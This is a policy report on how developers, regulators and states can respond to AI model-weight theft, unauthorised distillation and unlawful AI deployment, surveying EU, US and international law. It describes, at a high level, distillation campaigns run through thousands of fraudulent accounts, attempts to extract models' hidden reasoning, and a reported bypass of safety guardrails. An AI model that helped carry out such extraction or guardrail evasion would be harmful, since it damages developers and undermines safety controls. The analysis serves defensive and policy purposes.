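# Responses between warnings and sanctions for AI model theft and unlawful AI deployment

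## What lies between a warning and a sanction

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A developer produces them through months of training on expensive chips, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without repeating that work. Many commercial developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and sell only the model's answers to customers' questions, so customers never see the weights. Laws, licences and contracts determine who may hold a model, who may learn from it and who may put it into use.

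When a firm or government steals an AI model or deploys AI unlawfully, the developer that lost its model, a regulator, or another state must decide how to respond. The mildest response is a letter of complaint. Near the other end are measures commonly called sanctions, such as freezing a company's assets or revoking its licence. Between the two, a responder can publish the violator's name, send in auditors, cut off its supply of chips, order it to repair or delete a system, or sue. This report calls these measures intermediate responses, and the firm or state they are aimed at the target.

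### Four kinds of violation

Model theft in the strict sense means taking a model's weights without permission. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for other businesses, may have been a victim in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders came in through an outside cloud provider and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". The business magazine Inc. Russia, citing the company, listed model weights among the compromised material. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also lists "partially created" models among the losses, but attributes their loss to an earlier break-in the same month.

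Other thefts and intrusions look similar but do not involve taking a model's weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026), he had taken more than 2,000 pages about chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Those pages would help someone build an AI supercomputer, but they contain no model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how users got into Mythos, reportedly by guessing where it was located. They were able to use the model without permission but did not obtain a copy.

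Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, then trained an Alibaba model on them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes this as one of many such projects. Distillation is unauthorised when the owner of the first model has not agreed to it. It can also be done on a much larger scale than in a university project. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

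Unlawful deployment concerns the use of a system, whoever built it. One form is deployment without a required permission, as when a company sells hospitals a diagnostic model before the health regulator has approved it. Another is continued deployment after an order to stop, as when the regulator orders the model off the market and the company keeps serving the same hospitals from a server abroad. This second form puts the regulator in a weaker position, because the company already knows its conduct is unacceptable and would learn nothing new from another warning.

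### Whether distillation is theft

American politicians and developers often call distillation theft, as does the title of a bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) considers what kinds of property a distiller might have stolen and finds that none fits. Copyright could protect a model's software code, but distillation cannot copy that code, and machine-written text without enough human authorship is not copyrighted. Patents protect inventions, and training on outputs does not by itself copy one. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but developers show ordinary outputs to anyone with an account.

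That leaves the terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A distiller who ignores these terms breaks a contract, but that is not in itself theft. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, points out that such terms are private agreements that differ between providers and change frequently.

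The better argument for calling distillation theft is that someone with thousands of false accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim to proceed against a defendant accused of scraping online insurance quotes in bulk, although anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj doubts that the case extends to distillation, because it also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. He says the position would change if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, the intermediate working that developers keep from customers, but as of July 2026 he saw no evidence of this.

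Sokhansanj's factual premise has become shakier since he wrote. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of reasoning among Chinese firms' tactics (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). OpenAI said that it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Neither statement establishes that anyone obtained complete reasoning in quantity.

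The think tank IAPS takes the opposite view in *AI Distillation Attacks*. It calls distillation "IP theft at scale" and suggests using a 2022 US law against trade-secret theft, but concedes that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret "would be a novel interpretation". Officials also hedge on whether distillation is theft. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened consequences for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some of it does not. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to IP theft, but made no commitments.

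For ordinary outputs, Sokhansanj seems to have the stronger argument under present US law. Distillers are more clearly exposed to legal liability for how they gain access. Using false identities, or opening new accounts after the developer has closed the old ones, could breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. Whether the conduct is called theft or breach of contract matters because heavier responses depend on it. Under the 2022 law, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners he identifies as responsible for significant trade-secret theft, but a breach of contract triggers no such requirement.

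### Two meanings of "sanction", and a test

A warning is a message that conduct is unacceptable. Whatever its tone, it leaves the recipient's rights, access and supervision unchanged. If the sender publishes the message and names the firm, the response is no longer just a warning, because it may harm the firm's reputation.

Diplomats and regulators both use "sanction" to mean a punishment, but they mean different kinds. In foreign policy it is a measure against a foreign state, company or person, typically an asset freeze or a broad ban on trade. In regulation it is a fine or the loss of a licence, imposed on a firm that the regulator supervises. So a diplomat who rules out sanctions on a developer may have no objection to its home regulator fining it, even though the regulator would call that fine a sanction.

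A measure lies between a warning and a sanction if it changes the target's reputation, supervision, access or legal standing in order to obtain compliance rather than to punish. A measure that changes none of these is a warning, and one that changes them to punish is a sanction. Purpose is hard to observe from outside because governments give the reasons that suit them, so it often helps to look at how the measure ends. An order to repair a system lapses when the firm repairs it, while a fine for last year's conduct remains due however well the firm behaves this year.

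Purpose alone does not distinguish many foreign-policy sanctions from the responses between warnings and sanctions, because governments that freeze assets usually say that they too want compliance, and often offer to lift the freeze in return for it. These sanctions differ in breadth. An asset freeze or a general trade ban affects all of the target's business, including the parts that have nothing to do with the violation.

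### The measures

Eight families of measures pass the test, at least in their usual forms. The table runs roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Who can use it | What it costs the target | Can the responder reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Any government, regulator or developer with evidence | Reputation, and perhaps customers and investors | Only partly; a retraction seldom reaches everyone who read the accusation |
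| Closer supervision (audits, inspections, extra reporting) | A regulator with authority over the firm, or inspectors whom a treaty admits | Staff time, legal fees, some secrecy | Yes, though inspectors keep what they have learned |
| Restricted access (to chips, cloud computing, models or public contracts) | Governments that control exports or purchases; companies that sell the service | Slower development, dearer supplies, lost sales | Yes, but the target may have found another supplier by then |
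| Corrective order (fix, withdraw, retrain or delete) | A regulator or court with jurisdiction | Engineering work; in a deletion, the product itself | A repair or withdrawal, yes; a deletion, generally no |
| Temporary suspension | A regulator or court; in practice also an app store or cloud host | Revenue and users while it lasts | Yes, by design |
| Court proceedings | Developers, regulators, and states where a court has jurisdiction over both sides | Legal costs, disclosure of documents, the risk of an injunction or damages | The claimant can settle or withdraw before judgment |
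| Withdrawal of cooperation | A state or company that was cooperating voluntarily | Joint research, shared safety information, diplomatic contact; the responder loses these too | Formally yes; trust comes back slowly |
| Technical disruption | A developer, on its own systems; against other people's systems, in practice a state | Anything from refused queries to damaged machines | A block, yes; damage, often no |

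The order is only a rough guide, because each family covers a wide range. Restricted access stands third, yet it can harm a developer more than a lawsuit. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but it expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a stake in how the rule is judged, but few court cases would delay a developer that much.

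Public naming takes the responder little effort and is difficult to take back. The three US agencies named six Chinese developers in their September advisory. The bill before Congress would go further by creating a standing public list of "attackers". Maldonado objects that the entries would probably rest on disclosures from AI companies rather than on independently checked evidence. She wants a public summary of the grounds for each entry, since a mistaken entry would harm an innocent organisation.

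Some court proceedings count as sanctions and others do not. A developer that sues for an injunction wants the conduct to stop, so the suit falls between a warning and a sanction. Charging someone with espionage, as in Ding's case, belongs with sanctions because the prosecutor wants a conviction and a sentence.

Technical disruption varies the most in severity. In its mildest form, a developer changes its own product. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. At the other extreme, a state sabotages a rival's data centre, which is too severe to count as an intermediate response.

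Governments have not agreed on the order in which to use such measures against one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the "escalation ladder" for breaches of an international AI agreement as an open question. It does sketch one early step, in which the parties respond to an alarm from routine monitoring with more expensive and more informative checks, such as sending inspectors or reviewing a data centre's logs.

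### Three hard cases

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports of US technology need a licence. It is legally an export control, but people call it a sanction in conversation, and the press uses the two terms interchangeably. For example, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* uses the word "sanctions" when describing the department's listing of Megaspeed, which the department suspected of diverting AI chips to China. Bessent, by contrast, named sanctions and Entity List designations as separate threats.

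A listing changes the target's position because the department presumes that it will refuse the licence. The standard for listing suggests that the aim is prevention, since officials need reasonable cause to believe that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, without having to prove an offence. The listed firm also keeps its bank accounts and can go on selling its products. A listing therefore belongs at the severe end of restricted access. But if Washington listed a developer to punish it for past distillation and gave it no way off the list, the listing would in effect be a sanction.

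Even a small fine is a sanction, because it punishes a past breach and paying it repairs nothing. A €20,000 penalty would barely affect a large AI company, and almost any measure in the table could cost it more. A responder that moves from a chip restriction to a modest fine has therefore moved to a sanction while reducing the pressure on the company. A charge that accrues for each day a firm disobeys an order is harder to classify. It takes money as a fine does, but its purpose is compliance, since it stops when the firm complies. It is probably best treated as part of the corrective order it enforces.

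A developer can close a customer's accounts without any government involvement. This counts as an intermediate response because the customer loses access and the developer's aim is to stop the breach. Closure may have little practical effect, however, because a distiller who buys through a network of resellers can move to fresh accounts. One such network held 20,000 of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found. IAPS concludes that the expected loss to distillers is trivial. Closure does have a legal effect, because a distiller that had previously broken a contract may also break the law against hacking if it returns under a false name.

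The same act can also affect a company that committed no violation. Notion, a software company, disconnected its systems from Fireworks after the October breaches to protect its own customers' data. Fireworks was itself the victim of the break-in. Notion's act was a precaution, so the test does not apply to it.

### Five types of target

The effect of any of these measures depends heavily on how much the target relies on something the responder controls, whether the target can comply, and whether a government protects it.

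A responder can reach a firm that has staff, assets or a licence in the responder's territory. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and a US judge can order xAI to produce documents or pay damages. A foreign firm that did the same would be outside that judge's practical reach unless it needed something from the United States. How much firms depend on the United States varies, even within one country. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around Huawei's own processors. Even so, one source expected the new US restrictions to delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027, which suggests that having an alternative supplier has not yet made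 Zhipu independent of the United States.

A state-backed firm is a private or mixed company whose government supports, shields or directs it. State backing can be hard to prove. The US agencies wrote that the six developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than direction. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. Shielding is easier to see. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by September 2026 China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. (The word has a narrower meaning in international law.) A private firm can therefore become state-backed during a dispute, if its government takes up its cause.

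The same criteria separate dependent states from major powers. A dependent state needs what the responder supplies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November chip rule created new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department added that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. At about the same time, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A major power has alternatives, can retaliate and answers to no regulator. When China replied to the Commerce Department in July, it defended the practice and made no concrete commitments. A responder can expect a similar reply from a major power that sees no reason to give way.

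A target may be willing to comply but unable to. Chinese developers have asked China's industry ministry where normal use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins, which suggests that some do not know what a complaint would require them to change. A small state may want to stop chip diversion but have nobody trained to inspect a data centre. A thief who agrees to delete stolen weights has no convincing way to prove that no other copy exists, so a responder that makes relief conditional on proof may be asking for something that even a willing target cannot provide.

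## What existing law allows against firms and states

A responder can use a measure only if some law permits it. A regulator's powers over a firm come from a statute and usually end at the limits of its jurisdiction. Governments have more freedom to act against each other, but international law still requires a legal justification for acts that are more than unfriendly. Lawmakers wrote most of the texts below for other problems, such as unsafe products, misused personal data and weapons exports. They fit unlawful deployment fairly well but model theft rather badly.

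### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission has had enforcement powers over their providers since 2 August 2026, and exercises them through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, evaluate the model. They can get access to the provider's programming interface or the source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for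 large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the Union.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as keeping documentation, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

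A provider can sometimes end the process early. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives usable help with attacks on power grids. In what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the provider might offer to block such requests and let outside testers check the block every quarter. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case, and the provider keeps its model on sale. This option is available only for models with systemic risk, and only for commitments that mitigate the risk. A smaller provider that has failed to publish a summary of its training data has no equivalent option.

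The Commission may start with the milder steps, but the Act does not require it to, and the sequence is less strict than the numbering suggests. Of the measures in Article 93, only the request to reduce a systemic risk depends on an earlier evaluation. Article 101 also allows a fine for any intentional or negligent infringement of the relevant rules. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for a breach without requesting corrective action, provided it first showed the provider its preliminary findings and heard the reply.

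The EU AI Act barely addresses model theft. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so if an intruder copies a model's weights, the developer that lost them is the party most clearly exposed to enforcement. A thief that offered the copy in Europe would have a provider's duties only if it met the Act's definition of a provider, which is someone who develops a model or has one developed. A company that runs a copied model under a new name has arguably done neither. The Commission can more easily enforce the Act against a company that distills another developer's model, because that company has trained a model of its own. But training on another developer's outputs without permission does not in itself infringe the Act.

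Withdrawal is also a weak remedy for models whose weights are public. The provider can take down the download page, but copies on other people's computers will still work. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the Union before they offer a model there, which gives the Commission someone to contact. But the Commission's leverage comes from access to the European market, so a firm that sells nothing in Europe has no sales to lose if it is ordered out.

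National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 lets them order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply. This is probably the more useful power against unlawful deployment within Europe.

### American powers over suppliers, models and deadlines

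The United States has no comparable supervisor for AI models. Officials there use older powers, each with its own trigger.

The quickest measure is the "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally changes export rules by publishing them for a whole industry. Its regulations also let it tell a single company that it now needs a licence to send a particular item to a particular country or customer, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in, for example, a weapons programme or a military supercomputer. An official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. In 2022 the department used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD selling their best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published general rules.

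The letter goes to the supplier, who may have done nothing wrong. If a foreign developer has distilled an American model, the department would write to the company that sells the developer its chips. The developer loses that supply but receives no instruction it could obey, and a rival supplier can keep selling until it gets its own letter or a rule covers it. The recipient has few ways to contest the letter in court, because federal law exempts export-control decisions from most judicial review.

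In June 2026 the department reportedly sent such a letter to Anthropic, requiring it to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that users could bypass their safety guardrails (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Mills calls this the first direct US export control on model weights. The department seldom publishes these letters, so the exact terms are hard to confirm. If the account is right, the power covers models as well as chips, but it would still do little about theft. A licence requirement restrains companies that apply for licences, but an intruder who is already breaking the law can send the weights abroad without one.

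A deletion order requires a company to delete the model itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, usually obtains one through a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without an admission of wrongdoing. Everalbum, a photo-storage app, had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures without proper consent. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures, and pictures it had kept after promising to remove them. The idea is that a company should not keep a product made from data it had no right to use.

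The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Once an order is final, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation. A company ordered to give up a model therefore faces a penalty only if it tries to keep it.

The same reasoning would suit a model built from stolen material, but the FTC's deletion orders have protected deceived consumers, not competitors whose material was stolen. The owner of stolen weights would more likely sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which allows a federal judge to forbid the use of a secret and to order steps to protect it, which could include destroying every copy. The statute also covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or committed part of the theft in the United States, as someone who broke into an American server presumably did. For a distilled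 model, the owner of the original would first have to win the trade secret argument that Sokhansanj expects it to lose. In either case, a court order would be effective only against a defendant with something to lose in the United States, such as assets or business.

Some state laws give violators time to fix a violation before any penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying a system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. A company avoids a lawsuit if, within that time, it fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its internal policies. Otherwise, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.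 A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

A cure period works for a fault that the company can undo, such as a chatbot that it can retrain, but it works badly for theft because returning a file does not make its contents secret again. An operator who expects the notice can also plan to use an unlawful system without penalty until the sixtieth day. The Texas law covers neither stolen weights nor distillation.

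### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, a bill aimed directly at distillation. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it could reach the developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as well as larger Chinese companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, through querying that gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or simply violates terms of service that prohibit training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match between the timing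 of the queries and the other model's development.

Under this definition, a breach of terms is enough by itself, with no minimum volume, so an American company could widen the definition by editing its user agreement. The bill applies only to foreign persons, which leaves out American distillers such as xAI. The definition also requires querying, so on a natural reading the bill does not cover an intruder who copies weights from a server, even though its title includes "Model Theft" and its opening statement mentions the acquisition of weights.

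The bill would first require the government to determine, within 180 days of enactment, which foreign entities have carried out such attacks and which sell fraudulent accounts to the attackers. The government would also have to identify any agencies of China, Russia or another designated country that gave them material assistance. It would report to Congress 30 days later and provide annual updates for three years. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says this work is valuable because the public evidence comes mainly from the companies that complain, and does not show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation. The finding on government assistance could matter even more, since no existing US process requires such a finding for distillation.

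The bill's next measure is a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who conducted or directed an attack in the past year. An entry could stay online for up to five years. The bill protects confidential information that American developers supply, but gives the accused firm no notice, no right of reply and no procedure for getting off the list. This makes the list less effective at getting firms to comply, because a firm that stops distilling cannot be sure that its name will be removed. Sellers of fraudulent accounts are listed only if they also conducted or directed an attack.

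The bill would then require a committee of officials to vote on whether to add attackers, account sellers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. Its wording limits the vote to attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, though Just Security describes the review more broadly, as covering the entities that the assessment process identifies. The vote is due within 210 days of enactment, so if the assessment takes its full 180 days, the committee will have about a month of new conduct to consider. The required vote would not cover the distillation of American models in 2025, though the committee could still list the firms responsible under its existing powers. It is unclear whether the drafters intended to exclude earlier attacks.

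The last step is a sanction in this report's sense. The president "may" freeze the property of any identified entity under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. This power does cover attacks that predate the assessment. Just Security argues that the word "may" gives the bill its force, because the president can delay a freeze, attach conditions to it or trade it for verifiable commitments, and a mandatory trigger would prevent all three. The argument is good if the target believes the threat. But a president can also use this discretion to do nothing, and a Chinese developer that expects a trade deal to take priority has little reason to bargain. Just Security itself notes that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have been disappointing.

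The 1977 law already allows the president to freeze foreign assets after declaring a national emergency, and the bill does not waive that requirement. The bill would therefore add evidence and publicity more than coercive power. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for five full-time employees, cost $35 million through 2031, and affect very few additional people and entities. These figures describe a small programme, but they do not predict its deterrent effect.

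These measures would also burden American companies. Just Security expects an Entity List designation to require cloud providers and model platforms to screen customers more closely. A freeze would go further, affecting payments and hosting and raising hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moves the assessment and the list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It keeps the definition, the optional freeze and the narrow wording on the Entity List. The move could matter because Commerce already runs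 export controls, while State would have had to weigh each listing against wider relations with Beijing.

The House could vote only on defence bill amendments that its Rules Committee had selected, so offering an amendment was not enough to get it into the bill (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 to 206. The AI provision it describes is an incident-reporting programme for the Defense Department. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed four chip-export bills whose language lawmakers were circulating for the final version, and Huizenga's was not among them. His bill is not law, and its place in the defence bill is uncertain at best. If Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, when the current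 session ends, its supporters will have to start again under a Democratic majority.

The House is also considering a milder proposal. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 2026 bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. It would impose nothing on distillers. A committee had unanimously approved a definition six months earlier, but the new bill suggests that definition has not settled the matter.

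### What one state may do to another

The mildest kind of pressure under international law is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. A government can end a voluntary research exchange, refuse visas or stop sharing safety information for almost any reason. It does not have to show that the other state did anything wrong, or keep its response in proportion. Its own obligations are the only limit, so it can leave a safety dialogue that was merely announced in a press release, but leaving one that a treaty requires would be a breach.

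It can be hard to tell whether a measure is retorsion or breaks an international obligation. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to restrict exports by quotas or licences, with exceptions that include national security. The United States relies on that exception for its chip controls, which China challenged at the organisation in December 2022. A further restriction on chips is retorsion if the exception applies; otherwise it breaks the promise and needs some other justification.

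Countermeasures can supply that justification. They are acts that would normally breach international law but are permitted in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for them in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom. Some treaties have their own procedures for non-compliance, which take precedence.

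Countermeasures require a prior breach by the target state of an obligation it owed to the responding state. A government that acts on a mistaken view of the facts or the law commits a breach of its own, even if the mistake was honest. The responding state must also demand that the other state comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach. It must be reversible as far as possible and end once the other state has complied. Because the permitted purpose is to bring about compliance, a countermeasure may not be used as punishment. The articles also rule out countermeasures that involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

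Suppose a treaty gives two states equal use of a shared computing centre and forbids both from training certain models. If one state trains such a model there, the other can demand that it stop, offer talks and then suspend the violator's access to the centre. Deleting the violator's stored research would probably be unlawful, because nobody could recover it. The other state would have to restore access once the violator had stopped and repaired the harm.

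The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow a state to take urgent countermeasures without first announcing them, if it needs them to preserve its rights. This exception could matter for stolen model weights, since an announcement gives the holder time to make more copies. A small state may have few obligations to a major power that would matter if suspended, and the articles leave open whether allies may take countermeasures on its behalf.

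For model theft, even the first condition is hard to meet. No general treaty prohibits espionage in peacetime. France holds that a cyber intrusion into systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has maintained since 2018 that current international law contains no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promises were political and not legally binding. A government that wanted to respond to the theft of weights with countermeasures would thus have to identify the obligation that the theft broke, and other governments might disagree. Breach of an express treaty promise about AI would be much easier to establish.

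### When a firm's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as an intelligence service, and of companies that exercise governmental authority under its law. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it is also responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control.

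The International Court of Justice has read "control" strictly. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it lacked proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. An international criminal tribunal later proposed a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the court declined to adopt it in 2007.

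Under the strict test, state backing is far from enough to attribute a company's conduct to the state. The Commission's commentary to the articles says that a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. Encouraging conduct or knowing about it also falls short of instructing or directing it, so neither the Chinese policy documents nor the US agencies' September assessment would establish Beijing's responsibility for a particular distillation campaign. Under Article 11, a state can become responsible later if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy and decided to continue it. Defending a national company in a trade dispute is much less than adopting its conduct.

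### A theft without proof of state direction

Imagine that a state investment fund owns 40% of a robotics company. The company's engineers break into a foreign developer's servers and copy the weights of its best model. The developer's government has logs tracing the intrusion to the company's network, a speech in which a minister praised the company for catching up with foreign rivals, and intelligence that an official learned of the theft a week after it happened. It has no evidence that anyone in the ministry ordered or directed the intrusion.

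The theft therefore cannot be attributed to the state on this evidence. The fund's shares do not make the company an organ of the state, the speech was only encouragement, and the official found out too late to have directed the theft. If the victim's government responded by suspending a tariff commitment, it would commit the only provable breach between the two states.

The company can still face civil and administrative action, which requires less proof. An American developer can sue it for trade-secret theft and has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The Commerce Department can add the company to the Entity List on reasonable cause, and can send "is informed" letters to the company's chip suppliers without waiting for a court. H.R. 8283 would add little, because the company copied the weights instead of querying the model. None of these steps recovers the weights,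 but they can make it more expensive to run the model and build on it.

The victim's government can also ask the company's home state to investigate, secure the servers and stop the company using the model. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyber operations, and the victim's government would still have to show that the theft violated a right of its own as well as the developer's. The request is still useful because the home state can no longer claim that it did not know about the matter. If it refuses to investigate, the victim's government can complain about that failure without having to prove that the home state directed the theft.

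The victim's government can use retorsion from the first day, without proving that the other state directed the company behind the theft. It can refuse visas to the company's engineers, end joint research or leave a voluntary safety dialogue. The pressure this creates depends on how much the two states cooperated before the theft, so a government that broke off most cooperation years ago has little left to withdraw.

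## What theory predicts about starting low and escalating

The law often permits several responses to the same violation and seldom says which should come first. Most regulators begin with something mild and get tougher if it fails. Theorists developed the case for this approach by studying mines, nursing homes and polluting factories, where a regulator meets the same firms year after year and can close them down if it must. When a foreign developer has copied a model's weights, the regulator has no such continuing relationship with it and cannot close it down.

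### The case for gradual escalation

The standard account is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If the firm resists, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. The regulator returns to milder measures once the firm cooperates. Their example pyramid has no steps between a warning and a fine, such as audits or access restrictions, but Ayres and Braithwaite care about the pyramid's shape and expect each field to supply its own steps.

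Their argument starts from the claim that persuasion works on most violators. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and he met managers who took costly steps to comply even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Others cared only about money, and many had both motives at different times. The book cites Chester Bowles, who had worked on American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible.

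Bowles's figures are one official's impression of a wartime economy, but they show what a regulator risks by treating every firm as a likely cheat. Such a regulator offends the firms that meant to comply and encourages the industry to share methods of legal resistance. It also uses up its budget on litigation, so a punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more from staff. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspections rarely ended without a useful tip from a staff member. An AI regulator that hopes for tips from a company's engineers has the same reason to be civil.

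Mild measures also help a regulator find out which firms it cannot persuade. Suppose a company sells hospitals a diagnostic model without approval. The regulator cannot tell at first whether the company misread the rules or ignored them. If the regulator explains the rules and sets a deadline, a confused company will apply for approval and a defiant one will keep selling. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulatory enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. A regulator does well in that game by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it when it does, and forgiving it when it complies.

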